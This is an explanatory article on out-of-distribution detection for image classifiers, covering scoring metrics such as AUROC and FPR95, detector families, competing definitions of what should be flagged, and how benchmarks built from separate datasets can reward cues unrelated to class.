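# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks built from separate datasets, and whether detectors pass them on cues unrelated to the label

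## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned in training. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier has a fixed list of classes and gives each image one probability per class, and those probabilities always add up to one. A network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will therefore divide all its probability between cat and dog even when the photograph shows a fox. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption, meaning that models are trained and tested as if no other classes existed.

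Classifiers in real use soon meet inputs unlike their training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) mention a food classifier whose users upload selfies, and a driving system that meets an object absent from its training data and should hand control to a person.

Classifiers often make confident predictions on foreign inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs (its logits) into probabilities. Softmax uses exponentials, so a small lead in the logits can become a very large lead in probability. But they also found that the top probability tends to be lower on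 foreign inputs than on familiar ones, so it is useful for comparing inputs even when it is misleading on its own. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the field's name and with the practice of reusing existing datasets as the source of foreign inputs.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input x a number, the OOD score s(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. If a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, the detector flags x when s(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. Many papers flip the sign so that high scores mark familiar inputs, which only reverses the inequality.

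In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the classes and source that the model was trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that a benchmark treats as foreign, usually because their class is new. Developers can't know which OOD inputs a deployed model will receive, so they commonly set the detector's threshold using ID data alone. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, for example, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) set it so that a high fraction of ID inputs, such as 95%, passes.

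### New classes and new appearances

Test data can differ from training data in two ways that researchers try to distinguish. Here, P(x, y) is the joint distribution of images x and labels y in training, and P′(x, y) is their joint distribution at test time.

Covariate shift means that P(x) ≠ P′(x) while P(y|x) = P′(y|x). The images look different, but the right label for any given image stays the same. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a model trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs.

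Semantic shift means the classes themselves change. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, require the test and training data to have no labels in common. The fox photograph is a semantic shift for the cat-and-dog classifier.

These definitions are not settled. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) held fixed. That is hard to reconcile with the fox, since a training set of cats and dogs would hardly ever include such an image. Yang and colleagues are more careful in their survey, where they write that a shift in P(y) also shifts P(x), so a new class always brings a change in appearance. Benchmarks differ in how much else about the images' appearance changes. Wang and colleagues point to a common test that combines both shifts, in which a classifier for ImageNet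 objects has to reject images from Places, a collection of scenes.

### AUROC, by counting pairs

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For OOD detection, this is the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order.

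Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five OOD images the scores 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. That makes 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. A pair is in the right order when the OOD image has the higher score.

| OOD score | ID scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 | 4 |
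| 0.70 | all five | 5 |
| 0.80 | all five | 5 |
| 0.90 | all five | 5 |

The total is 22 out of 25, so the AUROC is 88%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score in the example would leave it at 88%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make bad mistakes on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and tested it against Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network's predictions for some of the garments had very little uncertainty.

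### FPR95, and two meanings of one name

A detector in use runs at a single threshold, so papers usually also report a measure taken at a single threshold. In its more familiar form, FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

No threshold can accept exactly 95% of five ID images, so we add fifteen more to the example, all scoring below 0.30. A threshold of 0.40 now accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, rejecting only the one at 0.60. It also wrongly accepts one of the five OOD images, the one at 0.30, so the FPR95 is 20%.

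That calculation follows *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) in treating ID as the positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. With only five OOD images, the detector must catch all five to reach 95%. The threshold therefore drops to 0.30, and two of the twenty ID images, with scores of 0.35 and 0.60, are wrongly flagged. This gives an FPR95 of 10%, half the figure calculated earlier from the same scores.

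*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers cite one another but switch between the two versions without explanation. Both are still in use in 2026. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets its threshold to catch 95% of anomalies, whereas *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive. AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the scores does not change which pairs are ranked correctly.

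The same improvement can also look quite different on the two measures. Liang and colleagues introduced ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a large constant and changes each image slightly to raise its top probability. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as ID data, and patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as OOD data. With one of their networks, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. They chose ODIN's settings using 1,000 images held out from the same OOD dataset, which no deployed system would have, though they report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs 40 methods under common rules, warn that tuning on the OOD data used for evaluation leads to overoptimistic results.

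### The main families of detector

Many of the detectors that recur in this literature are post-hoc: they are scoring rules for a classifier that somebody has already trained.

The oldest is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It flags an image when the largest class probability is low. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and the scene photographs of the SUN dataset as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 95%.

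Softmax keeps the differences between logits and throws away their overall level. Two later scores put the level back. One is simply the largest logit. The other is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and T is a constant, often 1. An input with high energy is flagged as out-of-distribution. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, had nearly equal top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On SVHN, FPR95 improved but AUROC got slightly worse.

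Feature-distance detectors use the features, the numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's training features, with one covariance matrix for all classes. It scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, which accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction. Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and use the distance to the k-th nearest training image. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, their method had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, against 37.94% for Mahalanobis. But Mahalanobis was far better on SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%) and far worse on LSUN, a set of scenes (67.73% against 18.50%), so the choice of OOD dataset can determine which detector scores better.

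A distance score can also use features from a network that wasn't trained as a classifier. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, trains a network without class labels to give two altered copies of one picture similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. Sun and colleagues tried a related method that uses labels to give images of the same class similar features, and their average FPR95 fell to 11.07%. This is evidence for contrastive training in general, but it doesn't establish how well the label-free version would have done.

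Generative models estimate the density P(x) of the training images, and a detector built on one flags images of low density. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself, so such a detector can miss them. Valdenegro-Toro describes a fix that divides the density by that of a second model fitted to background statistics, on the view that the background was obscuring the content's effect on the density.

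Zero-shot vision-language detectors use models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to map images and text into a shared feature space. The user names the ID classes, and the detector measures how well an image matches any of them, with no further training on ID images. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds the names of outlier classes to the list, so that an OOD image can match one of those instead.

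Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, spans several of these families. It trains the model on an extra set of outlier images. If the model is a classifier, it is trained to spread its probability evenly over the classes on those images. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the method achieved near-perfect scores on small benchmarks but did poorly on large ones. They attribute much of the early success to overlap between the outliers used in training and those used in the test. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

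### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that a detector told two test sets apart, but not which features it used. The pair count above used only ten numbers and the name of the set each came from, so it would still have been 88% if those numbers had measured brightness or the blur left by resizing. Images from two different datasets may differ in camera, file processing and subject matter as well as in class, and any of these differences could produce the ranking. A non-label cue is a feature that separates the ID and OOD test sets without determining the class. Such cues might help less on OOD sets that resemble the ID data (near-OOD) than on very different ones (far-OOD). In the extreme case, called label blindness, a detector's features could hold no information about the ID labels. Yang and colleagues, in the *ImageNet-OOD* paper, ask "what are modern OOD detectors actually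 detecting?" For benchmarks that pair separate datasets, the answer depends on how much of a published AUROC comes from the new classes and how much from the other differences between the datasets.

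## Deciding what the detector should flag

A benchmark needs a rule for which test images a detector should flag, and researchers have used at least three. Under new-class detection, the detector should flag any image whose true class is missing from the classifier's list. Under shift detection, it should flag any image from a different distribution than the training images, whatever its class. Under failure detection, it should flag any image the classifier gets wrong.

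Suppose the classifier learned from photographs of cats and dogs, and the new animal is a fox.

| Image | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | Accept | Accept | Accept if the classifier answers "dog", otherwise flag |
| Sketch of a dog | Accept | Flag | Accept if the classifier answers "dog", otherwise flag |
| Photograph of a fox | Flag | Flag | Flag |
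| Sketch of a fox | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The rules give the same result for both foxes, because the classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog" and both answers are wrong, but they differ on the dogs. Suppose a benchmark uses only dog photographs as ID data and only fox sketches as OOD data. A detector that responds only to pencil lines would get a perfect score, and so would one that recognises unfamiliar animals. Testing on dog sketches or fox photographs would distinguish the two detectors. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adds images like the dog sketch to its tests and counts them as ID.

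The rule for shift detection is the hardest to define. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It isn't clear at which step the images became OOD. They argue that only the training images themselves unambiguously belong to the training distribution. New-class detection has a clearer rule, but even there they wonder whether one of their most heavily brightened images still shows a dog.

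### The argument from context

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that detectors for object recognition should look for new classes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Images can differ from the training data in a great many ways, and we don't care about most of them. OOD detection therefore needs a context, such as the task the model is for.
2. The context determines which factors matter. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes. For a model that recognises objects, it is just a bed.
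3. A model should cope with changes in the other factors, such as the camera or the image compression. If we want an object recogniser to be less sure of a bed because it is in a kitchen, we are asking for a biased model.
4. So a detector should flag changes in the factors that matter and tolerate the rest.

They call the factors that matter "semantic". Their practical examples all involve new classes: a wildlife site that should refer an unknown species to an expert, a diagnostic tool that encounters an unfamiliar disease, and a self-driving car that encounters a new kind of vehicle.

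If the argument is right, pairing separate datasets is a poor test, because the datasets also differ in many ways that a detector should tolerate. Ahmed and Courville suspect that the field may only be getting better at recognising the quirks of particular datasets, and they show that very simple baselines do reasonably well on the usual pairs. They recommend holding out classes from a single dataset instead.

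### An unknown scanner

The third premise is the most open to attack. That a model *should* cope with a new camera doesn't mean that it does.

A hospital may start to receive images from a scanner that was not represented in its classifier's training data. If the diseases are the same as before, a new-class detector should flag none of these images. The hospital still has good reason to want a warning, because the classifier may perform worse on them. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that a change of scanner or imaging site reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings.

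The kind of change may also matter. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out that adjusting the classifier's output probabilities can often fix the problem if a disease simply becomes more common, but can make it much worse if the cause is a new scanner.

Their experiments also show that which detector to use depends on what it should flag. They compared whole batches of images, which is easier than judging images one at a time. On mammograms, with 250 examinations per batch, a test that used only the classifier's outputs caught 25% of scanner changes. Tests that compared image features caught at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights. For changes in how common a disease was, the output test did better. Missing a new scanner isn't necessarily a bad sign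 for an output test, since the classifier may still work well on the new images and give the same outputs.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, make a stronger objection. Some changes in appearance hide or remove the evidence that a diagnosis depends on, so a model can't be expected to cope with them. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on clean images, and accuracy dropped substantially on images with ink marks or colour charts. They think a detector should flag an image that lacks the necessary evidence even when the classifier guesses correctly. They accept that changes range from harmless to ruinous with no agreed boundary, so they state what they count as OOD in each experiment.

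Not everyone would flag the new scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use images from different hospitals as an example of something a model should often handle rather than merely flag. Wang and colleagues see a tension between coping with a change in appearance and detecting it, and propose a measure called Outlier-Aware Accuracy to account for both. Anthony and colleagues note that the records attached to a medical image can reveal a new device or site, though not an ink mark, so the hospital could identify the new scanner more simply by checking those records.

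The first two premises still hold. The hospital has a context too, and the scanner matters in that context. But one cannot list the tolerable factors from the task alone, without checking how the classifier behaves when they change.

### Flagging the classifier's mistakes

In failure detection, the detector should flag the images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues write Ω(x) for the right answer for image x and f(x) for the classifier's answer. An ideal detector accepts x when f(x) = Ω(x) and flags it otherwise, so it accepts a sketch of a dog if the classifier recognises the dog.

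Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that most papers on OOD detection say their main purpose is to detect a classifier's errors, but then don't test for that. The usual test labels each image as an inlier or an outlier, regardless of whether the classifier was right. A detector is therefore penalized for flagging an inlier image of a dog that the classifier has labeled a cat.

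They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among the accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better. Suppose we rank five images from most to least confident, and the classifier gets them right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the threshold loosens to accept one image, then two, up to all five, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to about 0.20. A perfect ranking would put both mistakes last and score 0.13. It can't reach zero because the classifier made two mistakes, so AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the detector's ranking.

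Which detector looks best depends on what it is meant to flag. Jaeger and colleagues found that MSP, the decade-old baseline, or a version of it averaged over several runs of the network, was best or close to best on ordinary test images and on every kind of shift except new classes. OOD detectors came out ahead mainly on new classes. They usually led when the new classes were very different from the known ones, and a Mahalanobis detector using features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, also led in several tests with similar new classes. For example, with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had a better AURC than the largest logit on ordinary test images, 0.070 against 0.088. When the new classes came from Tiny ImageNet, the largest logit led, with 0.270 against 0.321 for MSP. With SVHN, MSP was slightly ahead again.

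To see why the reversal happens, suppose the classifier gives a blurry photo of a dog a 55% probability of being a cat. MSP is low, so a detector based on it flags the image. This counts as a false alarm in new-class detection, because dogs are a known class, but as a success in failure detection, because the classifier was wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors scored higher on earlier benchmarks by accepting more misclassified images from known classes, rather than by catching more OOD images. That improvement disappears when detectors are also supposed to flag misclassified images.

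Even a perfect new-class detector would miss these errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated one by using the true ID and OOD labels as its output. Across 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's mistakes. This figure depends heavily on how many new-class images the test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 known images wrong and is then given 1,000 images of foxes, a new class. The perfect detector catches 1,000 of the 1,060 mistakes, or 94%. With 100 fox images, it catches 100 of 160, or 63%. New classes may well be rarer in use than in a benchmark, in which case the benchmark understates the share of mistakes the detector would miss.

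Failure detection also has drawbacks. Whether an image should be flagged depends on the classifier, so retraining the classifier can change the correct decision. A lucky guess by the classifier counts as a success, which Anthony and colleagues object to. Some users also want to find the new classes. Yang and colleagues mention data collection and systems that keep learning after deployment, where users want to find foxes so they can add them to the training set.

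### A cat among dogs and vehicles

New-class detection can require more than a list of known classes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles and is then shown a cat.

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and vehicles is shown a cat. The cat seems to belong to a new class because "cat" isn't one of the labels, but if the classifier learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is an unusual example of a class it already knows, like a sketch of a dog. Every animal in the training set was a dog, so this rule fits the data just as well as one that separates dogs from vehicles. More photographs of dogs and vehicles wouldn't settle the matter, since both rules would fit those too.

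Failure detection also requires someone to decide what the classifier's outputs mean before judging whether they are right. If the classifier puts the cat with the dogs, the answer is wrong if that output means "dog" but right if it means "animal". Shift detection would flag the cat either way, as long as we agree that a training set with no cats puts all cats outside its distribution.

Yang and colleagues avoided such cases in their own dataset. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to find the broadest reading of each known class that still kept the known classes apart, then chose new classes outside those readings. Under this method, "dog" becomes "animal", so the cat is left out of the OOD set. This gives cleaner labels, but it removes the very cases that a wildlife project looking for new species needs to detect.

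### Can a supervised classifier do the job?

In their 2025 position paper, Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for detecting OOD inputs, however it is scored. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

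Feature-distance detectors miss a new class whose features lie close to those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the known classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

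Even when the features contain the difference, the detector may not identify which feature directions show it. For networks trained on ImageNet, choosing the most useful directions raised Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required the OOD images, and the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Uncertainty-based detectors such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Li and colleagues identify two ways this differs from being OOD. First, images from known classes can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the detectors separated these from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Second, the classifier can be confident about images from new classes, as it was with pictures of striped textures, where detection was close to chance.

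They find the usual remedies unconvincing. One is to add an extra class for "anything else". They tested this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy is to use Bayesian methods, which measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but inputs from new classes can still appear however much data there is on the known ones.

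A density model of the ID data also can't tell us whether x is more likely to come from the OOD data than from the ID data, because that depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x) and the model gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data flags points far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the mean far to the left flags the points furthest to the right and reaches 92.1%. The perfect model does worse because it also flags points such as −3, which are unusual for ID data but even more unusual for OOD data.

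These examples show that a classifier's scores aren't guaranteed to work, but not that they are usually useless. The cats and dogs were a hard case by design, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors sometimes get reasonable benchmark results and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They also call some of the error irreducible because a classifier with access to both ID and OOD features couldn't remove it. That classifier was linear, so a detector with curved boundaries might still do better.

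*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) partly supports the position paper. Balachandran had found a document detector with an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, because the model had been trained on the benchmark's "OOD" class. Removing that class from training raised the AUROC to 91.1%. Balachandran calls this finding complementary to the position paper, since it concerns a fault that a better protocol can remove, not a limit of the task. In 19 settings without the fault, a linear classifier trained with the OOD labels could still separate the data with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched that performance. This supports the claim that detectors fail to use information the model contains. However, the 32.6% result shows that a badly built benchmark can produce a low AUROC, so a low AUROC alone is weak evidence for the position paper's broader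 thesis.

Much of the criticism of using uncertainty as a detection score also depends on what the detector is meant to flag. Flagging an ambiguous photograph with MSP is a mistake if the goal is to detect new classes, but that photograph may be one of the images most worth flagging if the goal is to catch the classifier's errors.

### When a cue is a shortcut

Whether a cue that separates two datasets is useful also depends on what the detector is for. A shift detector should pick up the noise pattern of an unfamiliar scanner. For failure detection, that pattern is useful to the extent that the classifier makes more mistakes on the scanner's images. For new-class detection, it is a shortcut, because a familiar disease can appear on an unfamiliar scanner and a new disease can appear on the old one.

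Evaluators should state what a detector is meant to flag before they call a cue a shortcut. Jaeger and colleagues point out that researchers test OOD detection methods on new classes. If the target is new classes, a detector that separates two datasets by the blur left from resizing is using a shortcut, even if it would work well for flagging badly resized images.

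## Pairing separate datasets to make a benchmark

To test a detector on new classes, researchers need images of those classes, and the easiest source is another dataset. Hardly any of these datasets were built for this purpose. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists nine that commonly serve as ID data, either in OOD detection or in the related field of defect detection. Seven began as image-classification datasets and two as collections of defective products.

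### The recipe

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark shows how the pairing works. The example here uses ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as ID data.

1. Choose the ID dataset, and train a classifier on it or download one.
2. Choose other datasets whose class names don't appear on the classifier's list.
3. Bring every image to the size the classifier expects. A typical procedure resizes each image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224.
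4. Pick the test images. OpenOOD uses 45,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as ID test data.
5. Set aside some images for choosing the detector's settings. OpenOOD uses the other 5,000 ImageNet images, plus 1,763 outliers from OpenImage-O, one of its OOD datasets.
6. Score everything, compute an AUROC for each pair of datasets, and average.

The third step can affect in-distribution and OOD images differently. CIFAR images are already the right size for a CIFAR classifier, but most OOD images must be shrunk first, which can leave artefacts that the CIFAR images don't have.

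The average in the last step gives each OOD dataset the same weight, whatever its size. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, MSP has an AUROC of 72.1% on SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images. Its average over SSB-hard and NINCO, which has only 5,879 images, is 76.0%, so its AUROC on NINCO must be about 80.0%. Pooling the images would count each image equally and give

(49,000 × 72.1 + 5,879 × 80.0) / 54,879 ≈ 72.9%.

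Averaging by dataset therefore adds about three points here.

### How the standard pairs arose

The oldest pairs use small images. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on SUN's scenes in 2016, and a year later Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. Later papers paired CIFAR-10 or the 100-class CIFAR-100 with some of SVHN, LSUN, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 (more scenes) and Textures (surface patterns). Zhang and colleagues complain that the software library PyTorch-OOD still included the ODIN paper's resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet in 2023, despite their obvious artefacts.

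ImageNet-1k then became the default ID dataset. Zhang and colleagues trace the use of iNaturalist (photographs of living things) and Textures as ImageNet benchmarks to the 2021 paper on MOS, a detector that sorts ImageNet's many classes into groups. The usual selections from SUN and Places also come from that paper. In 2022, the paper on another detector, ViM, added OpenImage-O, a selection of images from the Open Images collection. SSB, whose hard part has 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21k, appeared the same year. NINCO, whose images were all checked by hand, followed in 2023.

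Convenience probably explains much of why pairing separate datasets became common. The images are public and already labelled, and adding another OOD dataset takes no training. Holding out classes is more work, because removing 100 classes from ImageNet means training a new classifier, while a separate OOD dataset works with any downloadable ImageNet classifier. Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet training set unchanged so that they could evaluate existing models fairly. They also object that splitting a single dataset usually produces small problems, such as six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four.

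Because datasets are easy to add, papers became hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues charted the ID and OOD datasets used in more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern. The choice of OOD dataset can change which detector scores better, so two papers that used different OOD datasets could report different winners without contradicting each other.

### What OpenOOD fixed

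OpenOOD v1.5 has six benchmarks. Four are standard tests of new classes, and the other two also include altered images of known classes, which a detector should accept. The standard ones fix these groups:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
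| ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

If a detector has adjustable settings, the benchmark's software tries candidate values on validation images and keeps those that give the best AUROC. The validation outliers must not share any class with the test outliers. For CIFAR-10, they are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that the test leaves out. Outliers used in training must also come from classes that don't appear in the test.

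These rules keep the classes separate but allow validation and test outliers to come from the same dataset. Tiny ImageNet supplies both for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O supplies both for ImageNet. A setting that makes a detector sensitive to a quality shared by all Tiny ImageNet images will do well in validation and again on Tiny ImageNet in the test. Averaging in results from other OOD datasets limits this benefit but doesn't remove it.

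### What makes an OOD dataset near

OpenOOD sorts datasets into near and far groups by content for CIFAR and by difficulty for ImageNet. For CIFAR, the near-OOD images show particular objects, as CIFAR's own images do, and the far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other classes are close to them, so they put the datasets on which detectors performed poorly in the near group.

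This makes one of their findings partly circular. They report that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection, but they chose the ImageNet groups by detection difficulty. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses the same ImageNet groups but describes them as steps of increasing semantic dissimilarity rather than difficulty.

Similar content doesn't always make detection harder. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, and the energy score also does slightly better on the near group.

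Difficulty can also change with the classifier. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, ViM had an AUROC of 98.0% on Textures and about 78.6% on NINCO, which fits their labels as far and near. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a larger and more accurate model, and took the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. The order reversed, with 94.1% on Textures and 96.7% on NINCO. The copy of Textures used may still contain some known classes, which would lower its score, so the reversal isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a group based on difficulty in 2023 may need checking for a 2026 model.

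One alternative is to measure how close the datasets are. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses the vision-language model CLIP to compute four measures of the distance between each OOD dataset and the ID dataset. Two compare the overall distributions of image features, one compares the OOD images with the average image of each ID class, and one compares them with the names of the ID classes. The paper then uses a clustering algorithm to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. A dataset's group can change with the ID dataset. SVHN, for example, was mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny ImageNet.

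They present this as a way to avoid manual judgement, and three versions of CLIP gave nearly the same order for three of the four measures. Some choices remain, because the comparison with class names was unstable across CLIP versions, and on ImageNet the procedure favoured two groups instead of three. CLIP features also encode more than class, so an unusual style or background may make a dataset seem far by the two overall distances even if its objects resemble the known ones.

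### Different classes in similar pictures

The usual practice requires the two datasets to have disjoint classes. It also assumes, though papers seldom say so, that the datasets share little content of any kind, which makes it seem safe to label a whole dataset out-of-distribution without checking every image. Detecting new classes doesn't require this assumption. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, have disjoint classes, but both consist of 32 × 32 colour images from the same larger collection. A CIFAR-100 wolf can appear in the same sort of field as a CIFAR-10 dog, at the same size and with the same blur, and a CIFAR-10 detector should still accept the dog and flag the wolf.

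CIFAR-10 and SVHN also have disjoint classes, but almost everything else about them differs too. A detector could separate many of the images by their flat colours and printed digits, without having learned to recognise CIFAR-10 classes such as dogs.

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector has an average AUROC of 90.6% on the near group and 93.0% on the far group. This 2.4-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the contribution of non-label cues. Some of it may reflect class, since house numbers are also further from dogs as a class. The near score may itself benefit from non-label cues, because the near group includes Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures were processed differently.

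### Learning the difference between datasets from outliers

Examples of outliers can teach a detector to recognise their source. An invented example shows how this happens in tuning. A detector computes the score u + w·c, where u measures how unfamiliar the object is, c measures some trace of file processing, and w is the setting to tune. The two numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and both average 0 on ID images. On OOD images u averages 1. The tuning outliers come from a dataset with different processing, so c averages 3 on them. The AUROC on these outliers is then

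Φ((1 + 3w) / √(2(1 + w²))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For new classes with the same processing as the ID images, the 3w disappears from the numerator.

| Setting w | AUROC on the tuning outliers | AUROC on new classes with ID processing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | 99% | 59% |

Tuning selects w = 3, the worst of the three settings for recognising a new class. If the test outliers come from the same dataset as the tuning outliers, the benchmark score will be 99%, which will hide the problem.

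Early ODIN evaluations risked leakage because the tuning and test outliers came from the same source. ODIN clearly beat MSP in those evaluations, but under OpenOOD's rules it loses to MSP on CIFAR-10, scoring 82.9% against 88.0% on the near group and 88.0% against 90.7% on the far group. This reversal is consistent with leakage, but OpenOOD also uses a different network and leaves out the resized datasets with artefacts. Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered. ODIN also has few settings to adjust, and Krumpl and colleagues searched only eight combinations in their study of training methods. Such a small search can at most favour a cue that the score already picks up.

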